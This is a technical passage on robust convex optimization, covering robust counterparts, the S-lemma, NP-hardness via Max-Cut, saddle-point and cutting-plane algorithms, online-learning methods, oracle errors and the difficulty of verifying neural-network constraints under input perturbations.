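Duality also covers sets with curved boundaries. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2008) show in *Selected topics in robust convex optimization* that the counterpart of a linear constraint generally takes its type from the set. A set described by linear inequalities leads to a linear program, and one described by conic quadratic inequalities leads to a conic quadratic program. The table lists the term that each of several common sets adds to ā·x.

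| Set of perturbations u | Term added to ā·x | Type of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Box, ‖u‖∞ ≤ ρ | ρ‖x‖₁ | linear |
| Ball, ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ | ρ‖x‖₂ | conic quadratic |
| Polyhedron, Du ≤ d | d·z, with Dᵀz = x and z ≥ 0 | linear |
| Part of a box (radius ρ) inside a ball (radius r) | ρ‖v‖₁ + r‖w‖₂, with v + w = x | conic quadratic |

In the last row, the solver splits x into two parts, computes the worst-case term for each part over one of the sets, and adds the two terms. The budget of uncertainty is a box intersected with an ℓ₁ ball, so the same method applies, which is why a linear program stays linear.

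### Functions that are concave in the perturbation

The same idea works when g(x,u) is nonlinear but concave in u. The graph of a concave function lies on or below each of its tangents, so the maximum of any tangent over U is an upper bound on the maximum of g. Tangents are linear, and the previous sections computed maxima of linear functions over U. *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial, 2012) turned this into a general theorem.

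Fix x and choose a slope v. Let h(x,v) be the largest value of g(x,u) − v·u over all u, including those outside U. Then g(x,u) ≤ v·u + h(x,v) everywhere. Let S(v) be the largest value of v·u over U, known as the support function of U. It follows that the inner maximum is at most S(v) + h(x,v). The theorem states that for a convex, closed and bounded U, under a mild condition on where g is finite, the best slope gives equality. So x is robust feasible exactly when some v satisfies

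S(v) + h(x,v) ≤ 0.

For example, take the constraint xu − u² ≤ 2 with u between −1 and 1. Here S(v) = |v|, and the largest value of (x − v)u − u² over all u is (x − v)²/4, so the counterpart is |v| + (x − v)²/4 ≤ 2. At x = 3, the slope v = 1 gives 1 + 1 = 2, so x = 3 just satisfies the constraint for every allowed u. The slope v = 0 gives 2.25, which exceeds 2 but doesn't show that x = 3 fails, because a poor choice of v gives a loose bound.

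S depends only on the uncertainty set and h depends only on the constraint function, so a modeller can look them up in separate tables and combine them. If g is also convex in x, the counterpart is jointly convex in x and v.

Requiring robustness can make a problem easier to solve. Suppose a constraint is ax² + y ≤ 1, where a is nominally −0.1. Its feasible region is then non-convex. If a may lie anywhere between −0.3 and 0.1, the worst value is always 0.1, because x² is never negative. The robust constraint is therefore 0.1x² + y ≤ 1, which has a convex feasible region.

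### Quadratic constraints and the S-lemma

Concavity in u is sufficient for an easy inner maximum, but one important exception does without it. Any quadratic function, convex or not, is easy to maximise over a single ball or ellipsoid. The tool is the S-lemma, which V. A. Yakubovich published in 1971. For a quadratic function q, it says that q(u) ≤ 0 for every u with ‖u‖₂ ≤ 1 exactly when some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

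−q(u) ≥ λ(1 − ‖u‖₂²) for every u, inside the ball or not.

If a suitable λ exists, then q ≤ 0 on the ball, because the right side is at least zero there and so −q(u) is too. Surprisingly, the converse also holds, so a suitable λ exists whenever q ≤ 0 on the ball.

Take (x + u)² ≤ 9 with u between −1 and 1, at x = 2. The left side is convex in u, so the theorem for concave functions does not apply. But λ = 3 works, because

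9 − (2 + u)² = 3(1 − u²) + 2(1 − u)².

Both terms on the right are nonnegative when u is between −1 and 1, so the constraint holds. At u = 1 both terms are zero, so x = 2 leaves no slack.

*Robust Solutions of Uncertain Quadratic and Conic-Quadratic Problems* (Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos, 2002) derives the robust counterpart of a general convex quadratic constraint, ‖Ax‖₂² ≤ 2b·x + c, when A, b and c all depend linearly on a perturbation u in a ball. The nominal constraint is conic quadratic. The robust constraint requires a quadratic function of u to be non-negative everywhere, which means that the matrix M of its coefficients must be positive semidefinite (zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z). A problem with such requirements, on matrices whose entries are linear in the variables, is a semidefinite program, a more general class than conic quadratic programs. Solvers are significantly slower for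 this class, and the matrix can be large. If A has 50 rows and there are 20 uncertain numbers, it has 1 + 20 + 50 = 71 rows.

In *Robust convex quadratically constrained programs*, Goldfarb and Iyengar (2003) proposed three classes of uncertainty sets for which the robust quadratic problem remains conic quadratic. A modeller with some freedom over the set's shape may therefore choose one of these to avoid a problem that takes more computation to solve.

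### Where exact counterparts stop

The S-lemma needs a single ellipsoid. With a box in place of the ball, the same kind of quadratic constraint becomes intractable, as a problem about networks illustrates. Suppose that each node i of a network carries an uncertain number uᵢ, and that a decision x scales all of them. The constraint is

¼x² × (the sum of (uᵢ − uⱼ)² over all linked pairs) ≤ k.

If u lies in a Euclidean ball, the inner maximum is x² times a constant computed from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which software finds quickly even for large networks. If instead each uᵢ lies between −1 and 1, the sum is a convex function on a box, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every uᵢ is 1 or −1. Each corner divides the nodes into two groups, and the number of links between the groups is a quarter of the sum. At x = 1, the robust constraint therefore holds exactly when every such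 division cuts at most k links.

This is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos use the more general problem of maximising a convex quadratic over a box to show that checking even a single decision can be NP-hard. They add that approximating the maximum to within about 5% is also NP-hard. The difficulty lies in computing the inner maximum, so a better method for choosing x would not remove it.

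For three nodes that are all linked to each other, a quarter of the sum equals ¾(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²) − ¼(u₁ + u₂ + u₃)². Its maximum over the box is 2, since no division of the nodes cuts all three links. Its maximum over the ball of radius √3, which just contains the box, is 2.25. With k = 2, the box allows x up to 1 and the ball only up to about 0.94. The worst case over the ball is easy to compute, and any x that is safe for the ball is also safe for the box, but the largest x allowed is about 6% smaller.

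Diehl proves that when g is convex in u, its maximum over a polytope (a bounded polyhedron) can be found by checking the corners. This is hard only because a polytope can have so many corners. Ten uncertain intervals lead to 1,024 ordinary constraints, but thirty lead to more than a billion. An ℓ₁ ball has only two corners per dimension, or 20,000 in 10,000 dimensions. A sum of convex functions that each depend on one uncertain number is also easy to maximise over a box, because each term can be maximised separately by checking its two endpoints.

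More complicated constraints need simpler uncertainty sets to keep the robust counterpart tractable. With linear constraints, the counterpart is tractable for every set in the table and many others. For conic quadratic constraints, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call tractability a "rare commodity", and even a box can make the counterpart intractable. In their 1998 paper, they show that for semidefinite constraints the counterpart is intractable in general even when the set is a single ellipsoid.

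### What a counterpart costs

Even when the worst case can be computed and removed, the counterpart can be much larger than the nominal problem, because each robust constraint brings its own multipliers and equations, as Postek and Shtern point out. Diehl's general formulation for concave functions adds, for each robust constraint, one variable per uncertain number and one per inequality that describes the set. For a problem with 200 decision variables and 100 constraints, each with 50 uncertain numbers in a set described by 100 inequalities, the counterpart has 200 + 100 × 150 = 15,200 variables and about 15,000 constraints. If the function is linear in u and the set is a norm ball, the dual-norm formula keeps the problem at 200 variables and 100 constraints, so it is worth looking for a closed formula first.

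Tu, Chen and Yue (2024), in *A Max-Min-Max Algorithm for Large-Scale Robust Optimization*, raise two more objections to counterparts. The usual solvers for counterparts rely on interior-point methods, which scale worse than simpler gradient methods. The reformulation can also hide structure that would speed up the computation, as when a quadratic constraint over a ball becomes a large matrix condition. These drawbacks are the main reason for methods that solve robust problems without forming a counterpart.

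### Approximate and exact methods beyond concavity

When no exact counterpart is available, a modeller can use a stricter constraint that is easier to check. Every decision that satisfies it is robust feasible, but it may reject some good decisions. For example, if g is not concave, the tangent bound of Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial, S(v) + h(x,v), still bounds the inner maximum from above, though perhaps not tightly.

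For quadratic constraints over a box, the easy half of the S-lemma gives such a bound, with a separate λ for each coordinate. Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and Roos prove a limit on how conservative it can be. Any decision their approximation rejects would violate the constraint for some perturbation if the box were π/2 times as large in every direction, an increase of about 57%. For an intersection of several ellipsoids, the factor grows only with the square root of a logarithm. With ten ellipsoids that each restrict 20 directions, it is about 3.8.

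They argue that such factors matter little in practice, because modellers seldom know the size of the uncertainty set that precisely. The argument is persuasive for the π/2 bound when the radius is a rough guess, but weaker when a specification or threat model fixes the radius, because the approximation may then reject a decision that meets the requirement.

For smooth functions that are not quadratic, a bound on curvature can be used in place of concavity. Diehl describes two methods for a unit ball. Linearisation sums the value of g at u = 0, the dual norm of its gradient there, and L/2, where L is an upper limit on the upward curvature of g. Lagrangian relaxation adds to g a multiple of 1 − ‖u‖₂² large enough to make the sum concave, and searches for the multiple that gives the lowest bound.

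Suppose a decision gives the constraint 2u₁ + u₂² ≤ 2.5 on the unit disc. The true maximum of the left-hand side is 2, at u = (1, 0). The gradient at zero is (2, 0) and the curvature bound L is 2, so linearisation gives an upper bound of 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and wrongly rejects the decision. Lagrangian relaxation adds 1 − u₁² − u₂² to the left-hand side, which leaves 2u₁ + 1 − u₁², whose maximum is exactly 2. With a valid L, the relaxation is never looser than linearisation, and it is exact for concave functions and, if L is tight, for quadratic ones. But it needs extra variables for every constraint. Some users of linearisation set L to zero because they have no curvature bound, and so lose the guarantee.

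Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues, in *An exact method for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems*, avoid the loss altogether for functions that are sums of products, where each product is a linear function of u times a concave one. An example is a linear constraint with errors both in the coefficients and in carrying out the decision, (a + u)·(x + v) ≤ b, where the product u·v is neither convex nor concave. The method also covers robust convex constraints. A convex function is the maximum of its tangents, so taking the worst case over tangents as well as perturbations turns the function into a sum of products.

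The method starts with a short list of perturbations and finds the best decision for that list. It then computes the true inner maximum of each constraint by branch and bound. A convex relaxation gives an upper bound, and a local search gives a lower one. If the two differ, the method cuts the uncertainty set in half with a plane and repeats the calculation on each piece. It adds any perturbation that violates a constraint to the list and repeats the process until no perturbation violates a constraint.

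Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the method converges to the global optimum under mild assumptions, and report solving problems that earlier methods could not. But the class includes convex quadratics over a box, and therefore Max-Cut, so the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities on some instances.

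## The saddle-point form and the algorithms built on it

A solver can also leave the inner maximum in the problem and improve x while searching for worse perturbations. This avoids the extra variables and harder problem classes that come with a robust counterpart, but the solutions are approximate and most of the guarantees depend on convexity.

### Deriving the form

The Lagrangian of the robust problem puts its multipliers on the inner maxima: f(x) + λ₁φ₁(x) + … + λₘφₘ(x). Because no λᵢ is negative, λᵢφᵢ(x) is the largest value of λᵢgᵢ(x,uᵢ) over Uᵢ. A single maximisation can therefore choose the multipliers and the perturbations together, and the robust problem becomes

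minimise over x the maximum, over λ ≥ 0 and uᵢ in Uᵢ, of f(x) + λ₁g₁(x,u₁) + … + λₘgₘ(x,uₘ).

As with the ordinary Lagrangian, this maximum is f(x) if x is robust feasible and infinite otherwise. Nothing in this step requires convexity.

If the maximising side instead chooses λ and u first, the minimising side can still respond with the robust optimum, which makes every added term zero or negative. Each choice of λ and u therefore gives a lower bound on the best robust objective value. If the bound for some choice equals that value, that choice and the robust optimum form a saddle point. A solver can then show that its x is nearly optimal by producing a λ and u whose bound is close to f(x).

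Not every robust problem has a saddle point. In the earlier example of guessing a number u between 0 and 1, the smallest worst-case squared error is 1/4. If the adversary has to name u first, the guesser chooses x = u and the error is 0. The gap arises because (x − u)² is convex in u, not concave. The gap closes if the adversary may randomise, because no guess has an expected squared error below 1/4 when u is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

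### What each assumption contributes

Postek and Shtern reverse the order in two steps, which rely on different assumptions. The first step exchanges x and the multipliers. It requires the problem to be convex in x and to satisfy Slater's condition, which means that some decision x̂ satisfies every robust constraint with slack.

The second step holds λ fixed and swaps the order of minimising over x and maximising over u, using a theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958. Suppose that h(x,u) is continuous, convex in x and concave in u, that x and u range over convex sets, and that at least one of these sets is closed and bounded. Then minimising over x the maximum over u gives the same value as maximising over u the minimum over x. For fixed non-negative multipliers, the weighted sum of the constraint functions meets these conditions as long as each gᵢ is convex in x and concave in u. The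 uncertainty sets are closed and bounded, so x can range over an unbounded set.

Without a strictly feasible point, the multipliers can grow without bound. An example is minimising x over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, subject to 2ux − u² ≤ 0 for every u between −1 and 1. The worst u is x, so the inner maximum is x² and only x = 0 is robust feasible. For a multiplier λ of at least 1/2, the lower bound is the minimum of x + λx², which is −1/(4λ). This bound approaches the optimal value, 0, as λ grows, but no finite multiplier attains it.

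A strictly feasible x̂ also limits how large the multipliers can be. At a saddle point, f(x̂) + λ₁φ₁(x̂) + … + λₘφₘ(x̂) is at least the optimal cost f\*. If every robust constraint holds at x̂ with slack of at least s, this sum is at most f(x̂) − s(λ₁ + … + λₘ), and therefore

λ₁ + … + λₘ ≤ (f(x̂) − f\*)/s.

(Postek and Shtern print the largest slack in the denominator, but their proof gives the smallest.) An algorithm can use any lower bound on f\* in this formula and then search for multipliers in a bounded region.

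### Making the maximising side concave

Sion's theorem applies to u for a fixed λ, but an algorithm changes both together, and λg(x,u) is generally not concave in the pair (λ,u). In the one-constraint example, we maximise x subject to ax ≤ 10, with a between 0.9 and 1.1, so the Lagrangian for minimising −x is −x + λ(ax − 10). At x = 10, the term λ(ax − 10) is 0 at (λ,a) = (0, 0.9) and 2 at (2, 1.1). If the term were concave in (λ,a), it would be at least 1 at the midpoint (1, 1), but it is 0 there.

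Replacing u with v = λu repairs this. The term becomes λg(x,v/λ), called the perspective of g. Take two pairs (λ₁,v₁) and (λ₂,v₂) with perturbations u₁ and u₂. At the midpoint of the pairs, the ratio v/λ is a weighted average of u₁ and u₂, with weights proportional to λ₁ and λ₂. Because g is concave in u, its value at this ratio is at least the same weighted average of g(x,u₁) and g(x,u₂). Multiplying by (λ₁ + λ₂)/2 shows that the perspective at the midpoint is at least the average of its values at the two pairs, as joint concavity requires. If λ is zero, v must be zero too, and the term is defined as zero.

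In the example, v = λa, the Lagrangian is (v − 1)x − 10λ, and the permitted pairs (λ, v) satisfy 0.9λ ≤ v ≤ 1.1λ. The two test points become (0, 0) and (2, 2.2). Their midpoint is now (1, 1.1), which corresponds to a = 1.1, and the term there is exactly 1.

At the saddle point, v = 1, because otherwise minimising over x would push (v − 1)x down without limit. Maximising then makes λ as small as v ≤ 1.1λ allows, which is 1/1.1, or about 0.909. This gives a = v/λ = 1.1 and a value of −9.09, which matches the robust optimum x = 9.09. As in the first section, the multiplier measures how much the best x rises per unit increase in the limit, so raising the limit from 10 to 11 raises the best x by 0.909, to exactly 10.

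At v = 1, the Lagrangian does not depend on x, so the optimal λ and v do not determine x. The solution is x = 9.09 because, at that value, changing λ or v cannot increase the Lagrangian. A solver for such problems must track x throughout, instead of computing λ and v first and recovering x from them.

Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization*, presented a version of this substitution, which they credit to Arkadi Nemirovski, but argued against using it. Projecting onto U may be simple, but it is unclear how to project onto the new set of pairs (λ,v). The perspective also tends to be steeper and more sharply curved than g, which slows gradient methods. They note that testing feasibility with only one robust constraint requires no multiplier, and so no substitution.

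In reply, Postek and Shtern show that for the usual uncertainty sets, the projection has either a formula or a quick solution by bisection, a search that repeatedly halves an interval. When U is a ball of radius ρ, the pairs form the cone ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρλ, and projecting onto it takes one short calculation. They add that the new form allows a complicated set to be split into simpler ones, with a separate projection onto each. They concede that, with the same kind of gradient step, their general method has a worse constant than Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's. The objection about speed therefore stands, but the projection is still feasible to compute, at least for standard sets.

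### The slope of a worst case

To improve x, a gradient method needs to know how the inner maximum φ changes with x. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, provides the answer. Suppose that U is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in x, and that this gradient changes continuously with x and u. The theorem, as stated in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020), says that the slope of φ at x in a direction r is

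the largest value of r·∇ₓg(x,u) over all u that attain the inner maximum at x.

If a single perturbation u\* attains the maximum, φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇ₓg(x,u\*). The solver can therefore find u\*, hold it fixed and differentiate g as if u\* did not depend on x.

A step along the negative gradient for one worst-case perturbation can fail to reduce the maximum when several perturbations tie. For example, |x| is the maximum of ux over u = 1 and u = −1, and both attain it at x = 0. The gradient with respect to x is 1 for u = 1, so a descent step moves left, and −1 for u = −1, so a descent step moves right. Either step increases |x|.

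No direction could have lowered |x| from its minimum at 0, but the same thing happens at points where φ can still be lowered. Let g = 2ux₁ + x₂ with the same two perturbations, so that φ = 2|x₁| + x₂. At the origin, moving in the direction (0, −1) lowers φ. The gradient at u = 1 is (2, 1), and a step of size s against it leads to (−2s, −s), which raises φ from 0 to 3s, however small s is.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry and colleagues, 2017), which made training neural networks on worst-case inputs standard, contains this mistake. One of its corollaries states that stepping against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows with an explicit counterexample that such a step can raise the loss,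 whatever the learning rate, and proposes a way of choosing the direction that uses the theorem correctly.

Convex problems avoid this trap for a different reason. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains that if g is convex in x, the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ, meaning the slope of a linear function that touches φ at x and lies on or below it elsewhere. Unless x is already a minimiser, a short enough step against a subgradient brings x closer to the minimisers, even if it raises φ. In the two-variable example with x₂ limited to at least −1, the minimum is at (0, −1), a distance of 1 from the origin. The step to (−0.2, −0.1) raises φ from 0 to 0.3 but reduces the distance to 0.92. Convex methods converge because their steps reduce this distance, which is not guaranteed in non-convex problems.

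### Cutting planes with a worst-case oracle

*Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes a method that alternates between two tasks. The method keeps a list of perturbations for each constraint, starting with only the nominal data.

1. Find the best x for the perturbations on the lists.
2. Ask a worst-case oracle for the worst perturbation of each constraint at this x.
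3. If the largest violation is at most the tolerance ε, stop. Otherwise, add every violating perturbation to its list and return to the first step.

For ax ≤ 10, the list starts with a = 1 and the first solution is x = 10. The oracle returns a = 1.1, for which x = 10 violates the constraint by 1. With a = 1.1 added to the list, the solution becomes x = 9.09, the oracle finds no violation, and the method stops. The exact method of Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues, described at the end of the previous section, has the same structure, with branch and bound as its oracle. *Semi-Infinite Programs for Robust Control and Optimization* (Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2024) traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Blankenship and Falk.

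Each solution comes from a problem with fewer constraints than the full one, so its objective value is a lower bound on the best robust value. Mutapcic and Boyd show how to make the solution robustly feasible by mixing it with a strictly feasible point. If the solution violates the constraints by at most V and the strictly feasible point has slack s, a mixture with weight V/(V + s) on the strictly feasible point satisfies every robust constraint, because φ is convex. In the example, x = 10 has V = 1 and x = 5 has s = 4.5. The mixture is 9.09, so this repair would have found the optimum after one round.

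The proof that the method stops is a packing argument. Suppose g changes by at most K per unit of distance in x. If round k did not end the process, its solution violated some constraint by more than ε at a perturbation uₖ. All later solutions satisfy the constraint at uₖ, so each lies more than ε/K away from the solution of round k. The solutions therefore all keep this distance from one another, and only finitely many such points fit into a bounded region. For a ball of radius R in n dimensions, there can be at most

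(2KR/ε + 1)ⁿ

of them. (Mutapcic and Boyd omit the factor of 2, because they use the diameter of some small balls as a radius.) The argument does not use convexity in x or concavity in u. Convexity in x only makes the first task practical, and an exact oracle takes the place of concavity in u.

With 50 variables and KR/ε = 10, the bound is about 10⁶⁶ rounds, but in practice the method needs far fewer. In one of Mutapcic and Boyd's tests, it chose weights for 40 antennas whose positions could be off by 0.03 wavelengths along each axis. It found a very good design in 10 rounds and reached a tolerance of 0.0001 in 20. Position errors barely affected the robust design, whose unwanted response was 0.205 with the antennas in their nominal positions and 0.212 in the worst case. In a separate test with 50 variables, starting each round from the previous solution cut the total work over 20 rounds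 from 622 Newton steps to 124. Mutapcic and Boyd estimate that robust optimisation typically takes three or four times the work of the nominal problem, not counting the oracle.

When a robust counterpart is also available, neither approach is always better. Bertsimas, Dunning and Lubin (2015), in *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization*, found that for ellipsoidal sets the counterpart was better on linear problems, but neither approach dominated when some variables had to be integers. Running both in parallel on the same problem took between 50% and 75% of the time that either method took alone.

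### Learning the worst perturbation online

The lists of perturbations make each problem larger than the last, and the oracle must find a worst case from scratch in every round. The first of two methods by Ben-Tal and colleagues avoids both by keeping only one current perturbation per constraint. It solves the feasibility problem of finding an x that satisfies every robust constraint. To minimise an objective f(x) as well, one adds the constraint f(x) ≤ t and searches for the smallest feasible t by bisection.

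In each round, the method updates each uᵢ by one projected gradient ascent step on gᵢ, then solves the nominal problem to within ε with these perturbations as its data. If no x is feasible for these perturbations, the robust problem is infeasible, and the method reports this and stops. Otherwise it runs for T rounds and returns the average x̄ of the solutions x₁, …, x_T.

The guarantee comes from online learning, the study of decisions made one after another before their rewards are known. A learner's regret is the total reward of the best fixed choice in hindsight minus the total reward the learner received. For concave rewards, projected gradient steps keep the regret after T rounds to at most GD√T, even if an opponent picks the rewards. Here G bounds the length of the gradients in u, and D is the largest distance between two points of U.

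The proof for one constraint then takes three steps. Let uₜ be the perturbation in round t.

- The nominal solver ensures that g(xₜ,uₜ) ≤ ε in every round, so the average of these values is at most ε.
- By the regret bound, no fixed u in U would have given an average more than GD/√T higher. With T = G²D²/ε² rounds, this difference is ε, so the average of g(xₜ,u) is at most 2ε for every u in U.
- Because g is convex in x, g(x̄,u) is at most the average of g(xₜ,u). Hence g(x̄,u) ≤ 2ε for every u in U.

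The number of rounds grows as 1/ε² but does not depend directly on the number of variables, whereas the bound for cutting planes grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the one-constraint example, if x is at most 12, then G = 12 and D = 0.2, so a tolerance of ε = 0.01 requires 57,600 rounds, compared with the two that cutting planes took.

The average can be robust feasible even if no single iterate is. Suppose the constraint is ux ≤ 0, with x and u both between −1 and 1, so that only x = 0 is robust feasible. When u is slightly positive, the nominal solver may return x = −1. The next gradient step then makes u slightly negative, and the solver may return x = 1. Each solution violates the constraint by 1 under its worst perturbation, but the average after an even number of rounds is 0.

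### Replacing solvers with gradient steps

Solving even one nominal problem per round can be impractical if the problem is very large. In Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan's method, both sides take only gradient steps. The method needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε) iterations, where the logarithm comes from the bisection on the objective value.

In their experiments with robust portfolios, cutting planes needed about 2 rounds on average, at 4.9 seconds each, while the gradient method needed about 960, at 0.015 seconds each. With 100 variables, cutting planes finished in 0.5 seconds and the gradient method in about 6. With 700 variables, cutting planes took 23.7 seconds, the gradient method 24.5, and a hybrid that paired an exact worst-case oracle with gradient steps on x 20.1. These results favour cutting planes until the nominal problem becomes slow to solve.

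Postek and Shtern remove the bisection by using the saddle-point form with v = λu. Their general method takes a projected subgradient step downhill in x and uphill in each pair (λ,v), then averages the iterates. After N steps, the constraint violation and the error in the objective value are both of order 1/√N, so reaching a tolerance of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps. The method needs a bounded region for the multipliers, which requires a strictly feasible point with known slack. In the running example, x̂ = 5 has slack 4.5, so if x is at most 12, the multiplier is at most (12 − 5)/4.5, or about 1.56. In harder problems, finding x̂ may require solving another robust problem.

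If each g is linear in x for fixed u and linear in u for fixed x, Postek and Shtern have a faster method that takes on the order of 1/ε steps. For a tolerance of 0.001, that means about a thousand steps instead of a million, up to constants. Each iteration takes a trial step in x, updates the multipliers and perturbations using the trial point, and then retakes the step from the original x using the updated values.

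A simple game shows why the trial step helps. One player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it, so the saddle point is (0, 0). If both take plain gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the pair spirals outwards, reaching 12 times its starting distance from the saddle point after 500 steps. With the trial step, the pair spirals inwards to less than a tenth of its starting distance. Averaging can also make up for the plain method's circling, but more slowly than the trial step does.

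Recent work extends the faster rate beyond this linear case. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *Exploiting Problem Structure in Optimization under Uncertainty via Online Convex Optimization*, obtain errors of order 1/T after T rounds under certain assumptions of strong convexity or smoothness (a limit on how fast the gradient changes). Thilakasiri and Boob (2026), in *First-order Methods for Variational Inequality Problems with Semi-Infinite Constraints*, update x, the multipliers and the perturbations in a single loop. Their errors after K steps are of order 1/K for smooth problems and 1/√K otherwise, and a variant for smooth problems needs no advance bound on the multipliers. Their method projects only onto the original simple sets, never onto the set of pairs (λ,v), which answers much of the objection about difficult projections.

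| Method | Work in each round | Rounds for tolerance ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes (Mutapcic and Boyd) | a growing problem in x and an exact worst case | (2KR/ε + 1)ⁿ at most, often 10 to 20 |
| Online learning (Ben-Tal and colleagues) | a nominal problem and a gradient step in u | order 1/ε² |
| Gradient steps (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan) | gradient steps in x and u | order (1/ε²) log(1/ε) |
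| Saddle point, general (Postek and Shtern) | subgradient steps in x and (λ,v) | order 1/ε² |
| Saddle point, g linear in x and in u (Postek and Shtern) | two steps in x and one in (λ,v) | order 1/ε |
| Single loop, smooth g (Thilakasiri and Boob) | gradient steps in x, λ and u | order 1/ε |

### Errors in the worst-case oracle

An oracle has error τ if the perturbation u it returns always satisfies g(x,u) ≥ φ(x) − τ. The cutting-plane method stops when the reported violation is at most ε, so the true violation is at most ε + τ. To guarantee full feasibility, the modeller can require a reported value of −τ or lower.

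Mutapcic and Boyd's antenna problem has an error bound of this kind. The response is not concave in the antenna positions, but once the phase of the combined signal is fixed, the worst position of each antenna can be found separately. Their oracle tries 36 phases and takes the largest result, which falls short of the true maximum by at most 0.76%.

The second online-learning method by Ben-Tal and colleagues assumes that g is linear in u but allows U to be non-convex, as long as an oracle can approximately maximise linear functions over it. In each round, the method adds up the gradients from all past rounds, adds a random vector and passes the sum to the oracle. With high probability, the final violation is at most 4ε, with ε from the nominal solver, ε from the regret and 2ε from an oracle with error ε. If the oracle has a separate error τ, the bound becomes 2ε + 2τ. More rounds and a more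 accurate nominal solver can shrink the first term but not the second.

Gradient methods for convex problems degrade in a similar way. Suppose u falls short of the inner maximum at x by at most τ, and let r = ∇ₓg(x,u). Then, for any other decision y,

φ(y) ≥ g(y,u) ≥ g(x,u) + r·(y − x) ≥ φ(x) − τ + r·(y − x).

This is the subgradient inequality weakened by τ, so the step can make the solver's estimate of φ wrong by at most τ.

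If the inner problem is concave, the solver can make τ as small as necessary. *First-Order Methods for Solving Convex (Strongly) Concave Minimax Problems with Functional Constraints* (Xu and Ying, 2026) uses this to solve each inner problem just accurately enough for the next step. Its method applies to problems whose objective contains the inner maximum and whose perturbations must satisfy constraints of their own. It takes on the order of 1/ε gradient steps in x and 1/ε^1.5 in u, or 1/ε in u if the objective is strongly concave in u.

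An oracle with no known error bound gives no guarantee, because the value it reports is only a lower bound on the inner maximum. In the earlier example with eleven grid points, an oracle that checked only those points would understate the maximum by 50, and the error would not show in its output. Mutapcic and Boyd acknowledge that they cannot determine whether a decision is robust feasible with such an oracle. They suggest searching more thoroughly before the final decision, for example from more random starting points, which makes a mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

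Wehbeh and Kerrigan describe the same dilemma in robust control, where a controller must keep a system within limits despite disturbances. Local solvers are fast enough but cannot guarantee a global optimum, while global solvers require too much computation for larger systems and longer planning horizons. One remedy is to check the final decision separately, because a certificate that φ(x) ≤ 0 is valid no matter how the solver found x.

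For neural networks, an approximate maximiser also undermines the use of Danskin's theorem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply unless the inner problem is solved exactly, but that training with approximate solutions still works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the resulting gradient can mislead the outer step if the perturbation is far from the worst one. The practical success is evidence that the gradients are often useful, but it does not bound the remaining constraint violation.

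### Why averaging fails for neural networks

The online-learning and saddle-point methods of Ben-Tal et al. and Postek et al. return an average of many decisions, and the proof for the average uses convexity in x. A network's output is not convex in its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Let its output for an input z be max(0, θ₁z) + max(0, θ₂z). The output is |z| both for θ = (1, −1) and for θ = (−1, 1), which swaps the two units. The average of these parameters is θ = (0, 0), which gives an output of zero for every input. If the constraint requires the output to be at least |z| − 0.1 for every z between −1 and 1, both original networks satisfy it, but the averaged network falls short by 0.9 at z = 1.

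The first two steps of the online-learning proof do not use convexity in x. They show that, for each u, the average of g(xₜ,u) over the rounds is at most 2ε. A random draw from the T decisions therefore satisfies the constraint on average, for every fixed u, but any individual draw may violate it badly, as in the example where every solution was −1 or 1. The argument still needs a nominal solver that succeeds in every round and a regret bound for the perturbations. For a network, the solver would have to train to a guaranteed accuracy, and the regret bound fails because g is no longer concave in u.

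## Why the inner maximum is hard when the constraint contains a neural network

The classical theory can handle the inner maximum when the constraint function has a convenient shape: linear or concave in the perturbation, or quadratic over a single ball. A neural network usually has none of these shapes. Suppose a constraint requires some output of a network with parameters θ to stay below a limit for every perturbation δ of the input in U. Even with θ fixed and no training to do, it can be infeasible to decide whether the constraint holds. The argument has three premises:

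1. To show that θ is robust feasible, one needs an upper bound of at most 0 on the inner maximum. An attack, which is a search for a bad perturbation, gives only a lower bound.
2. A network's output is generally not concave in its input, so an attack that climbs from a starting point can stop at a local maximum far below the true one.
3. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method computes the maximum for every network, or even approximates it closely.

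If all three premises hold, any method of checking neural networks must take very long on some, return loose bounds on some, or be unable to handle some. The first premise follows from the definition of robust feasibility. The other two depend on how networks are built.

### Local maxima and on-off units

The standard unit in this literature is the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. It is convex, but later layers combine ReLUs with positive and negative weights, so the result is usually neither convex nor concave. Even with two units, a gradient-based attack can miss the maximum. Suppose the output is max(0, δ) + 2 max(0, −δ), with δ between −1 and 1. Gradient ascent from δ = 0.1 stops at δ = 1, where the output is 1, but the true maximum is 2, at δ = −1. If the constraint limits the output to 1.5, the attack misses the violation.

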